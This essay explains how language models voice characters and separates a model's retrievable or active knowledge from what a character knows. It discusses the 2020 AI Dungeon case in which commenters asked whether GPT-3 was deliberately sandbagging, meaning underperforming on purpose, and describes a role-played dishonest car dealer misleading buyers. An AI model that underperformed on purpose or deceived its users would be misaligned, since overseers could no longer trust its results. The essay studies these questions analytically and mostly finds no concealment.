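# Language models writing a character: why the model can know an answer that the character does not

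## How a language model writes a character, and what each of them can be said to know

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, from which it learns facts, styles and methods of reasoning, as well as the ways people get things wrong. Given the beginning of a story or dialogue, it writes the lines of whichever character speaks next, such as a physicist, a swindler or a seven-year-old. The answer it writes for that character can differ from the best answer it would give to the same question in another setting. This matters to anyone who tests language models by talking to them, because a wrong answer may reflect the character more than the limits of the model.

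A language model might write a classroom scene in which a teacher asks a pupil called Sam to add 17 and 25. Sam says 32. The teacher asks how he got that, and Sam explains that 7 and 5 make 12, so he wrote down the 2, and then 1 and 2 make 3. The right answer is 42, but Sam forgot to carry the 1, as children do. Whether the model also made a mistake depends on how it came to write Sam's answer, and on what it means for a program whose only task is to predict text to "know" a sum.

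### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given a text of n tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Once upon a time", for example, the word "there" gets a very high probability (*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, 2024).

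In training, the model makes many such predictions on existing text. Each prediction is scored by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the document. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. Since the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the loss for the passage is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

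This score measures how well the model predicts a document, whether or not the document is correct. If a schoolboy in a training document answers 32 to a sum whose correct answer is 42, a model that gave nearly all its probability to 42 incurs a large loss at that point. In a textbook's list of solved sums, the model would incur a large loss for favouring 32 that strongly.

The text a language model starts from is called the prompt. To continue it, a program draws a token at random from the model's probability distribution for the next token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. This process is called sampling. A common alternative, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different continuations on different runs.

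A model that has had only this training is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this phase pre-training. In the next phase, post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. This produces a chat model, the kind most people use, and the paper describes its assistant as a character too. A result about chat models need not hold for base models, because post-training changes which replies are likely.

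A base model can also hold a conversation if the prompt looks like the start of one. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that a question about the country south of Rwanda, followed directly by a bare statement about Burundi, is unlikely text. A script in which Fred asks and Jane answers is much more likely, because the training data contain many plays and film scripts. A simple dialogue system therefore puts a hidden preamble before the user's question. In Shanahan's example, the preamble describes a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and includes two sample questions with correct answers. The user's question follows, and the prompt ends where the agent should reply.

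### One network, every speaker

The same procedure produces Sam's lines. The text so far contains the teacher's question and ends with a cue for Sam to speak. The network processes all of this text and outputs a distribution for the next token. Anything in the text can affect that distribution, including the classroom setting, the teacher's tone and any earlier line in which Sam struggled with his homework. The program draws a token, perhaps "32", adds it to the text and runs the network again. When Sam's line is complete, the most likely continuation is a new line with the teacher's name, and the same network, with the same parameters, then writes the teacher's reply. It may write 42 as her correction seconds after writing 32 as his answer. In a chat system, the only difference is that the software stops at the user's cue and waits for a human to type.

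The text is the only record of who Sam is. The network forms internal states as it works, but it computes them from the text, and no separate component stores Sam's age or his marks in arithmetic. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chat program agrees to think of an object, answers yes or no to a series of guesses, and at the end names an object that fits all its answers. If the player asks it to regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. A program could do so too if it wrote the object down in a hidden note, but the note would then be part of the text. Likewise, until a line settles or hints at whether Sam can do long division, there are only more and less probable continuations.

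A pseudonymous 2022 essay supplied the terms "simulator" and "simulacrum" for this arrangement, and Shanahan and colleagues adopted them. The simulator is the base model and its sampling procedure, and a simulacrum is a character or other process that appears in the text when the simulator runs. Sam and his teacher are two simulacra of the same simulator. Milička (2024) makes the same division in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, but prefers the terms "substrate" and "entities" based on it, because some of these entities imitate nothing that exists.

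Shanahan and colleagues also describe this as role-play. A dialogue system plays a part set by the prompt, and if the model has generalised well, the most plausible continuation is what a person who fits the description would say. This lets people use ordinary psychological words about the part (Sam thinks the answer is 32) without applying them to the network. They acknowledge that the comparison misleadingly suggests an actor who has studied a role beforehand. An improviser is a closer comparison, but is still a single person with her own views. In their account, the model maintains a distribution of possible characters that narrows as the dialogue goes on, with no true voice behind them. They limit the account to base models and leave open how much of it still applies after post-training.

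They write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. This is close to true by definition, but it matters for Sam because one character's failure at a task doesn't show that the model would fail at it too.

### Four notions of knowledge

Researchers have used the word "knowledge" loosely. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces a common usage in which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model can complete one wording correctly and an equivalent wording wrongly. It is also unclear what a model knows if it represents Lionel Messi as playing for Inter Miami but not as living in Miami. Four narrower notions of knowledge are more useful for describing a model that writes characters.

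A model has retrievable knowledge of an answer if it gives that answer reliably under at least one prompt that does not contain it. For example, a base model has retrievable knowledge of who first walked on the Moon if it reliably continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". It has retrievable knowledge of the sum that Sam got wrong if it reliably completes a list of correctly solved sums with 17 + 25 = 42. The definition requires reliability because a model can guess correctly by luck, especially when the answers are small numbers, and it excludes prompts that contain the answer because the model could simply copy it.

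A wrong answer under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks retrievable knowledge. The definition requires only that some prompt works, so one reliable success is enough, while a failure rules out only one of endlessly many prompts. Early users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, encountered this problem immediately. *GPT-3* (2020), a post comparing story openings from four slightly different prompts, says that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Milička concludes more generally that "large language models cannot" means only that "we failed to find an entity based on this model that can".

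Taken strictly, the rule makes it impossible to establish that a model doesn't know something, and it encourages people to reword a question until the model gives the right answer. A prompt can give away the answer through a hint or a suggestive set of examples. Someone who draws twenty samples and keeps the right one has supplied the knowledge of which one is right. In practice, if a model fails on many varied prompts of a kind that work well for similar questions, it is reasonable to conclude provisionally that the model doesn't know the answer.

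Even a large number of samples from one prompt can miss something the model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. With two correct phrasings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, so a method that gets five of them right scores 5/6. An external method uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal method may also use hidden states, the numbers computed inside the network. For the internal method, the team trained a simple linear classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using these hidden states.

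The comparison covered three small chat models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The internal score was higher than every external one, by a relative average of 40%, though the gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

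The experiment involved no characters, and two features of its design limit what we can conclude about them from it. The team used a single wording for each question, so another prompt might have drawn out some of the answers that a thousand samples did not. The classifier also judged answers that the researchers had placed in the input. Its success shows that the network's states differ between right and wrong answers once the answer is in the input, but not that the right answer was present inside the network while the model was writing a wrong one.

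An active answer meets a stronger condition: the network represents the right answer during the run in question, whether or not the model writes it. Suppose researchers could read the network's state just before Sam's "32" and found 42 represented there. The right answer would then have been active, and some later step would have replaced it with the child's answer. But a network might also reach 32 directly, without ever forming 42, much as a novelist can give a child a believable wrong sum without working out the right one. Knowing that the model solves the sum elsewhere doesn't tell us which of these happened.

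The two remaining notions concern the text. Marks and colleagues print a short story, completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She does not know that he has been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. David's ambition is knowledge in the prompt, meaning a fact in the text given to the model. It counts as such once a sentence mentions it, even if the model wrote that sentence, because the model's output becomes part of the text for every later prediction. A character's knowledge is what the text implies the character could know, so it includes the ambition for David but not for Linda. If Linda thanks him warmly in the next line, the model has written her according to what she knows, even though the text mentions David's ambition a few lines earlier.

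### Where the model and the character differ

Setting the model's retrievable knowledge against the character's knowledge gives four cases.

| | The character could know the answer | The character could not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model can retrieve it | A well-informed assistant names the capital of France | Sam, who has not learned to carry, adds 17 and 25 |
| The model cannot retrieve it | A genius sets out a proof that the model cannot produce under any prompt | A caller from another town says whether the pot on your stove is full |

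The assistant and the caller are easy to explain. In Sam's case, a wrong line is a good prediction of what he would say, so a reader who counts it as the model's failure is mistaking Sam's error for the model's. The cell describes a case where the model's knowledge and Sam's answer can differ, but they don't always. If the text gives only faint signs that Sam is weak at sums, the model may well have him give the correct answer, 42.

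A description can make a character as much less able than the model as the writer likes, but it can't make her more able. If a story says that a mathematician has proved a theorem, the model can write her confidence, her colleagues' applause and several pages in the style of a proof, but the argument on those pages can be no better than the network can produce. Within that limit, how well a character does also depends on how much room she has to reason. Shanahan mentions the finding that the instruction to "think step by step" improves models' results on reasoning tasks. A genius who writes out her reasoning may therefore do better than one who must answer in a word, even though the network is the same.

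Missing facts produce the same mismatch as missing ability. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which cannot access websites or the date. If it is asked for the reigning champions while playing a knowledgeable assistant, it names France, the 2018 winners. A knowledgeable person would know the right answer or admit to not knowing it, but the model can only give the character its own knowledge, in which the latest champions are those of 2018.

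### Lying, error and invention

A wrong line can have other causes, and a reader can't tell which from the line alone. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have known better and made the character wrong on purpose, may have been unable to do better, perhaps because they shared the belief, or may have had some other purpose, such as hiding a code in the digits. Sam's wrong sum is deliberate if "deliberate" means only that the error fits the speaker. But when an assistant miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the model itself probably lacks the correct count. This is an ordinary error, and changing the character would not fix it.

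Lying is a different case because a liar knows the answer. Shanahan and colleagues describe a base model prompted to play a dealer who sells cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dishonest dealer well, the model must mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. A person who plays both buyers in separate conversations will notice that the dealer's answers conflict. Sam's answers would not conflict in this way, since he would tell the headmaster 32 as well.

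One proposed way to tell such cases apart is to regenerate the reply many times. A model that is making things up gives answers that differ widely in meaning, while one with a wrong fact stored in its parameters gives much the same answer every time. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but is likely to change its story depending on the listener. The test works less well when the character is described as having a particular level of ability. A pupil with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer on every run, just as a model with a wrong fact would, and a pupil who guesses will give varied answers even if the model can do the sum.

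A more direct check is to keep the sum and change the speaker. If an accountant in the same scene reliably answers 42, Sam's answer of 32 was part of the character. If the accountant and a worked example in a textbook also give 32, it is more likely that the model cannot do the sum, though failed prompts don't prove this. The model invents an answer when nothing in the text or its parameters fixes one for any speaker. For example, the name of the teacher's first pet will change from run to run, and no prompt will retrieve it because there is no fact to retrieve. Such invention is harmless in a story but misleads readers who treat the speaker as a source of facts.

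### Whether a text predictor knows anything

Some philosophers would deny that even the model knows the answer. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, anyone can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that* twinkle twinkle little. Armstrong on the Moon is a fact about the world and Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact about a novel, but for the network both are probable next words. Shanahan's underlying reason is that the model has no access to an external reality against which to check its words, and no other way to apply a standard of truth. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) repeats the point for simple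 conversational programs, which cannot check what they say against the world and update it. On this view, neither the model nor any character in the classroom scene knows that 17 plus 25 is 42.

The objection is narrower than it sounds, because Shanahan allows that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he meant to urge caution about describing models in human terms, not to take a metaphysical position on belief. He adds that less caution is needed as systems gain capabilities such as visual input. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define as having certain abilities, and treat its relation to the "worldly" knowledge of humans as a further question.

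Three of the four notions of knowledge don't require the network to believe anything or to hold anything back. Retrievable knowledge concerns which text the model produces under which prompts, and it resembles an encyclopedia entry that readers find under one heading and miss under another. Knowledge in the prompt concerns whether a piece of text contains a statement. A character's knowledge concerns what a reader may infer from that text, and a reader can say that Linda is unaware of David's plans without supposing that Linda exists. This assumes that the text is clear enough for readers to agree, which it sometimes won't be. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes much further and defends a realist view, on which the characters that models simulate in conversation can be understood as entities with minds, distinct from the model. Someone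 can accept or reject that view and still classify Sam's mistake in the same way.

The active answer assumes more. Unlike an encyclopedia, a network has an internal state that changes during use. Shanahan argued in 2022 that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences it predicts. The results of Gekhman and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since the hidden states of the models they tested separated right answers from wrong ones better than the output probabilities did. Shanahan could reply that the sensitivity belongs to the researchers, who used an answer key to train a classifier on those states, and that nothing in the network uses the signal as a mark of truth. Sam's sum doesn't require settling this dispute, because whether the network represents 42 as it writes 32 has an answer whatever one thinks about belief. Finding that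 answer requires a trustworthy method of reading the network, because a classifier powerful enough to do the addition itself would output 42 whether or not the network had computed it.

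## The reported examples, from a pupil who could not balance parentheses to a "supersmart" AI

An early dispute over a character's wrong answers concerned a pupil much like Sam. In 2020 Arthur Breitman, one of GPT-3's first users, used the text-adventure game AI Dungeon to try to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses. In the game, the player types an action or a line of speech and a language model writes what happens next. John kept getting the answers wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responded on Twitter that this could be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is.

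### John's lessons in AI Dungeon

A string of parentheses is balanced if each opening parenthesis pairs with a closing one later in the string. One can check this by reading from left to right, adding 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The count must never fall below zero and must end at zero. For `( ( ) )` the count runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string is balanced. For `( ) ) (` it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. This string also has two parentheses of each kind, but it is unbalanced because the third symbol has no earlier opening parenthesis left to pair with. A child can learn the rule, but applying it requires keeping a count, which a network must do internally if the character answers in one word.

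The model that wrote John's lines was probably not a pure base model. AI Dungeon announced its most powerful version, Dragon, as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned (trained further) on the game's own data. Nick Walton (2020), who created the game, said the fine-tuning used text adventures. Such a model still predicts text and has not become an assistant, but it is more likely to produce stories in which exciting things happen to the player.

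Walton said the game also differed from plain GPT-3 in that it disabled some tokens, trimmed unfinished sentences and gave the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. When a player wrote a custom opening, the game used GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, to write the first addition, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's own service. Walton called the game a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. The 1,000-token limit may have mattered for John, since a lesson with dozens of questions could easily exceed it. The model would then have been writing John without his first lessons in its prompt.

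### Three explanations and a bounty

Yudkowsky offered three explanations for John's failure. GPT-3 might be unable to recognise balanced parentheses, or it might be able to do so only under a different prompt. It was also possible that something inside the network had detected the pattern during this conversation, while the model wrote John as someone who got it wrong. In the terms used for Sam's sum, the model lacks retrievable knowledge in the first case and has it in the second, while in the third the right answer is also active. Yudkowsky took the last two seriously because GPT-3 predicts how a text continues. Someone who had read John's earlier answers, he argued, would hardly expect him to succeed in the next lines.

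Yudkowsky was most worried that nobody could tell which explanation was true. He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could say definitively whether GPT-3 had been "deliberately" sandbagging (performing below its ability) in that run. OpenAI could not collect the money merely by showing that GPT-3 failed on equally complicated strings under many other prompts. Yudkowsky conceded that such a result would settle the matter, but in a less interesting way.

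To win, OpenAI would have needed a record of the inputs and of the random seed, the number that fixes which tokens the program draws, to reproduce the run exactly. It would also have needed a way to interpret what the network computed. Yudkowsky expected nobody to claim the bounty. Nobody reports a payment in the thread that reposted his offer on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who study AI risk. One participant in the thread was 99% sure that OpenAI could not read the answer from the network.

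### What John's score can show

A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread counted 18 right answers among John's 32. If John had tossed a coin for each answer, he would have got 16 right on average, and 18 or more about 30% of the time.

The commenter took this as a sign that GPT-3 may not have been checking the strings at all. That is a reasonable reading, but the score would look the same if the model were playing a confused pupil well, because a pupil who doesn't understand the rule guesses and gets about half the questions right. The model could write those guesses whether or not it knew the answers, as long as it kept any it knew from affecting the guesses.

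A score of 18 out of 32 doesn't rule out a modest ability either. Even if the answers were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to about 70%. But the answers were part of one continuous text, in which each of John's mistakes could make the next more likely.

A much lower score would have been more informative. Guessing gives six or fewer right answers out of 32 only about 0.03% of the time, so a pupil who did that badly would almost certainly be responding to something in the strings. Another commenter proposed looking for a prompt that makes GPT-3 answer true-or-false questions wrongly far more often than chance. This could happen because the network computes the right answer and then writes the opposite. The questions would have to be chosen carefully, because a shallow rule can also score below chance on strings chosen to defeat it. For example, a pupil who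 only compares the number of opening and closing parentheses will always call `( ) ) (` balanced.

### The teacher's mistakes and the edited transcript

A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread noted that, by Breitman's own account, GPT-3 had also written wrong verdicts for John's teacher, and that Breitman had removed these from the version he published. This counts against the idea that John's answers were wrong only because of the character he was given. In Sam's classroom, the teacher corrects 32 to 42 because a teacher would know the sum. If John's teacher also misjudged strings, the simplest explanation is that the model was bad at judging them. A fictional teacher can also be incompetent, but nothing reported about this one suggests that he was meant to be.

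Removing the teacher's errors also changed the text the model had to continue. It now showed a reliable teacher correcting an unreliable pupil, and a model that predicts the next line will tend to extend that pattern. According to a third commenter, GPT-3 failed to learn the rule, got the first few strings mostly wrong, and then picked up the easier pattern of a character called Eugene telling John that he is incorrect. The teacher's apparent knowledge in the cleaned transcript comes partly from Breitman's choice of what to keep.

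John's level of ability was also inconsistent. GPT-3 wrote at one point that he had answered all the questions correctly by the end of the lesson, and elsewhere that he had learned all of elementary mathematics within a week or a day. Later he got a string wrong even though he had already been told its answer. The commenter who noticed this doubted that the model was following any consistent picture of John's mind. AI Dungeon's short memory could explain some of the inconsistency, since the earlier success may have dropped out of the prompt.

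The same commenter suggested reversing the roles, so that the player would write John's questions and the model would write the teacher's answers. If the teacher were more accurate than the pupil over many runs, the choice of speaker would be affecting the model's accuracy. Another commenter offered odds of three to one that John would be more likely to answer his first string correctly if the text began with him answering an unrelated question correctly. That bet relies on speaker inference, the use of clues in the text to predict how well a speaker will answer. Neither commenter reported testing their idea.

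### Other prompts for the same task

In a comment on Yudkowsky's thread, one user reported getting correct answers from GPT-3 with a plain prompt that labelled inputs and outputs and had no pupil character. GPT-3 correctly classified `( ) ( ( ) )` and `( ) ( ) ( )` as balanced, and `( ) ( ( )` and `) (` as unbalanced. The user said these were first attempts with no cherry-picking, and concluded that GPT-3 could learn to balance a small number of parentheses.

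Guessing would get all four answers right one time in 16. A cruder rule, which calls a string balanced if it starts with an opening parenthesis and has an even number of symbols, also gets all four right. That rule fails on `( ) ) (`, which was not among the four. So the result is decent evidence that GPT-3 could do better than guess, but weak evidence that it could apply the full rule, and little evidence of how it would handle strings as long as Breitman's. Another user with access to OpenAI's service found that GPT-3 could repair the parentheses in nested expressions such as f(f(f(x))) but not in bare strings. He suspected that GPT-3 had a general difficulty with counting internally. Another possible obstacle is that GPT-3 may read several adjacent parentheses as a single token, but Breitman seems to have put spaces between them to avoid this.

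Inside AI Dungeon, the most persistent tester in the thread had almost no success. He reasoned that if the model was only playing stupid characters, a clever one should do better, so he looked for mathematicians and people who were good at sums. He even offered one character $1,000 to take lessons. He reported that the characters still "act pretty stupid", and the game often skipped the test by writing that Bob had put the answer on the blackboard and was correct. A model tuned on adventures might be expected to write this, since Bob's success matters more to a story than the exact symbols he wrote.

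He then tried machines, which have no reason to be bad at the task. A fictional calculator was supposed to print whether an expression's parentheses were balanced, and at first he found it more reliable than the people. It then approved (A+B)² and rejected (A−B)², though their parentheses are arranged identically. It also called ((45)+5) = (50)+(55) unbalanced. The parentheses there do balance, but the two sides are not equal, so the model may have been using "balanced" to mean that an equation's sides are equal. That reading doesn't explain all of the calculator's answers, though, because it had approved the false equation (A+B)² = A² + B².

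A simulated session of the programming language Python did no better. Real Python rejects a line with an unclosed parenthesis, but the game responded to `a = (a + b` with the sound of a bell. The tester considered this evidence against play-acting, since an accurate imitation of Python would catch the error. The objection is that the text was still an adventure story about someone typing at a computer, and in such a story bells ring and programs produce the number the hero wanted. He noticed this himself, complaining that the game accepted mistakes and tried to give the result the programmer wanted.

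His last attempt was a custom story about a mathematician writing out balanced strings. The model produced examples for a while, then got stuck writing endless opening parentheses. He had the mathematician interrupt himself with "this is ridiculous", and the model copied the interruptions for a time before getting stuck again. He concluded that this was consistent with autocomplete and counted against role-play. But a model plays a role by completing text, so the two explanations are compatible. The endless parentheses do show that making the character a mathematician was not enough to make the output mathematically sound.

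Together, these attempts favour a version of the first explanation, that GPT-3 could handle some short strings under a plain prompt but could not reliably do what Breitman asked. The character may have made its performance worse. Nobody in the thread produced a prompt that worked reliably on strings of the same difficulty, so there is little reason to think John concealed anything. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, another post from the period, proposed a better procedure for this task. A tester would specify an exact method of prompting GPT-3 to classify parentheses, decide beforehand when a run ends, and then measure overall accuracy. That would prevent the tester from stopping at the first success or giving up just before one.

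### Whether writing a wrong answer is pretending

Many commenters focused on the word "pretending" rather than on parentheses. One pointed out on Yudkowsky's thread that a model trained to output likely text will obviously write something stupid if the prompt calls for a stupid speaker, and asked what was supposed to be surprising. Another said that calling this deliberate would be odd even if GPT-3 could judge parentheses correctly in other contexts. Breitman agreed with the sceptics. In his view, GPT-3 "didn't 'pretend' not to know", and much of the effect came from AI Dungeon. GPT-3 would probably define a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal) correctly if asked directly, but in a role-play it would predict that a stoned friend or a young nephew doesn't know.

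One reply used a stricter definition of "pretending", under which a language model deliberately pretends to be stupid only if it writes a *less* likely continuation to serve some other goal. By this definition, John's errors are not pretence even under Yudkowsky's third explanation, if a failing John was the most likely continuation. The network might contain the right answer and still only be predicting text. Yudkowsky had already warned against imagining that GPT-3 was trying its hardest to make John smart, so the disagreement was partly about whether anyone needed the warning.

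His defenders said that the case would matter even to people who found it unsurprising in theory. It would be an actual example of an AI leaving an ability unused because the character it presents would not have it, and critics who doubted that this could happen would have to explain it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if someone asks a system for a cartoon and gets one, it is hardly notable that the system could have produced a photorealistic picture. Likewise, a user who asks for a scene with a struggling pupil, such as John, has received what he asked for.

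The comparison works only if the user knows what he has asked for. Someone who requests a cartoon can see that the result is a cartoon, but someone who asks a character to do a sum may believe he is simply asking for the answer. The discussion also concluded that the John example was notable more because dialogues with characters make users especially likely to misunderstand the task than because the AI was deceptive. This seems right, and it means the problem lies in how users read the model's output rather than in the model's motives.

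It is still unclear how the model produces John's wrong answers. A participant compared John with a program that takes a photograph of a face and produces a side view of it. The program might build a three-dimensional model of the face or use some other method, and the picture alone doesn't show which. Likewise, only evidence from inside the network can show how the model produced John's wrong answers or Sam's 32.

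### Comparing a clever speaker with a dull one

The most useful proposal in Yudkowsky's thread did not require opening up the network. OpenAI's service let users see some of the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to possible continuations. So a tester could write two prompts, one for a clever speaker and one for a dull speaker, put the same question to both, and compare the probability of the right answer under each:

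P(right answer | clever speaker, question) and P(right answer | dull speaker, question).

The character is affecting the answer if the first is notably higher, but not if the two are similar. The proposer would repeat the test with harder and harder questions and plot the gap. There would presumably be a gap on easy questions if the dull speaker missed sums that the clever one got right, and it would close once the questions were too hard for the model to answer as either speaker. He noted that this measures only what the model can do without writing out its working.

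A fair comparison between characters uses the right answer's share of the total probability given to "balanced" and "unbalanced", rather than its raw probability. Suppose that for some string the model gives each answer a probability of 0.45 when a mathematician speaks, but 0.2 when a schoolboy speaks, because he may also say "um" or ask to go outside. The right answer is more than twice as probable from the mathematician, but its share is one half for both speakers, and neither does better than guessing. The test also needs equal numbers of balanced and unbalanced strings, because otherwise a speaker who always answers "balanced" could score better than chance.

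This measurement avoids the luck of individual draws and the temptation to keep only the good ones. It could rule out the first of Yudkowsky's explanations by showing that GPT-3 had an ability that a dull speaker's answers did not display. But it could not distinguish the second from the third, because a higher probability under one prompt doesn't show what the network represents under the other. The proposer called it an easy $1,000 for anyone with access to the service. But only OpenAI could collect the bounty, and the bounty was in any case for an answer about one particular run of the game.

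### Wrong answers corrected a line later

In another dialogue quoted in Yudkowsky's thread, the model seems to have the right answer while its character gets it wrong. The player asks Holo for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1, and she says 19 in a hopeful voice. Her face then drops as she reads the correct answer, 20, on a screen, and she says that she has lost again.

This resembles Sam's 32 followed by his teacher's 42, but it is one dialogue, and chance could easily have produced it. Once the story has said that 19 is wrong and that Holo narrowly lost, 20 is an obvious number to try next. The answer 18 would have made an equally good story, but a reader would have had no reason to save that exchange. To show that GPT-3 could retrieve the sum, someone would have to run the scene many times and count how often the screen showed the right answer. Even a perfect record would not show that 20 was active when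 the model wrote 19, because the model may have worked out the total only when it had to write the number on the screen.

*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong post based on conversations in AI Dungeon, drew a similar example from a reader. The prompt introduces the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly. The player asks how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, and Hawking says eight. The model then also writes the player's next line, in which the player politely corrects him to three. The reader concluded that GPT-3 "knows more than it often lets on".

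The correction is good evidence that the right answer was available to the model soon afterwards, although the model could have copied "three" from the question. It is much weaker evidence that Hawking's character caused the mistake, since the prompt says that he answers correctly, so a model writing him faithfully should have written "three". A better explanation is that the model sampled "eight" by bad luck, then corrected it because it was so plainly wrong. The reader posted what he called the complete transcript, and said he thought he had regenerated a reply only once, when the game froze. That makes the example more trustworthy than most, but it is still only one conversation.

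### Bob and the French book

Holo lacks an answer that the model may have. In a test from Yudkowsky's thread, the prompt itself states the fact that the character lacks. Bob is pretending to read a book in French, a language he doesn't know, and is unaware that the book is a history of the French Revolution. His friend Steve asks him for a summary, and the player asks a fictional Hawking what Bob would say. The answer shows whether the model tracks what Bob knows, because a model that merely reuses the text will have him talk about the Revolution.

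Hawking first answered for himself, saying that if he were reading the book, he would say the Revolution was bloody and brutal. When the player asked again about Bob, Hawking replied in one completion that Bob said he didn't understand it, and in another that Bob would say nothing because he had no idea what the book said. The user estimated that 20–30% of completions showed some grasp of what Bob knew. He also posted several that did not, including one in which Bob blamed a brother who had threatened to kill him if he caught him with a book.

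This user published the bad completions along with the good, which gives a far better picture of the model than a single success would. The percentage is still his own judgement, and the scene makes judging hard. In one completion Bob dismisses the book as full of inaccuracies, which looks like an error but may be a bluff, since Bob is pretending to have read it. Hawking also describes what Bob would say, so the model never writes Bob's own conversation with Steve. The result supports only the conclusion that GPT-3 in AI Dungeon could sometimes, but not reliably, keep a character ignorant of a fact in the prompt. Several years later, a base model handled a similar secret more gracefully in the story of Linda and David, though that too is a single story.

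Another participant had suggested a cleaner version with two characters and no narrator. Jean speaks French and John doesn't. The player talks to John in English for a while and then switches to French. If John carries on in French, the model is not restricting him to what he knows.

### Nonsense questions and "yo be real"

Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 a different kind of test in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used the model through OpenAI rather than through the game, and his prompt began with a factual question about life expectancy in the United States and its answer. He tried to confuse the model with questions that no normal person would ask. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but it also answered that his foot has two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. He concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to respond that a question was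 nonsense or that it didn't know the answer.

Nick Cammarata, another user, disputed this by changing the prompt. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's thread, Cammarata showed that GPT-3 would reject nonsense if the prompt identified it as nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* followed with a list of worked examples in which sensible questions get ordinary answers and nonsense questions, such as where rocks learn to play the piano, get the reply "yo be real". It then added one question at a time to the end of the list and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the answer, which give more information than a single sampled answer.

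In the terms used for Sam, Lacker was questioning a character who answers every question, as a quiz contestant does. His results were consistent with a model that could tell a foot from a spider but had no cue that it was allowed to reject a question. The new prompt supplied that cue, so Lacker's results no longer support the inference that GPT-3 could not reject nonsense. It is still unclear whether the model rejected questions because they were nonsense.

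Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also thought a later version of the prompt was flawed, because people may say "yo be real" not only to nonsense but also to a question that nobody could be expected to answer or would care about. He therefore allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He reported every question he tried with this prompt.

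GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco or Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Of its seven actual answers, five were right. Davis judged it better than chance at sorting the three kinds of question, but unreliable, and he stressed that the sample was small. When he ran some of the questions with the original two-reply prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to those it had met with "I don't know". Whether the model's speaker looked ignorant or mistaken therefore depended on which replies the prompt allowed. Davis does not specify which version of GPT-3 he used, and by 2022 OpenAI was also offering versions trained to follow instructions, so his result may not describe a base model.

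A comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a LessWrong post that used a later "yo be real" prompt, gives similar examples. GPT-3 dismissed a question about the size of Lysander Spooner's childhood home, though Spooner, an American writer, certainly grew up somewhere. It also confidently denied that Galileo had visited San Marino. The commenter suspected that GPT-3 was doing a sophisticated database lookup rather than telling sense from nonsense. Davis's point about natural speech applies here too, because a person asked about Spooner's house out of the blue might well say "yo be real".

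### The "supersmart" AI

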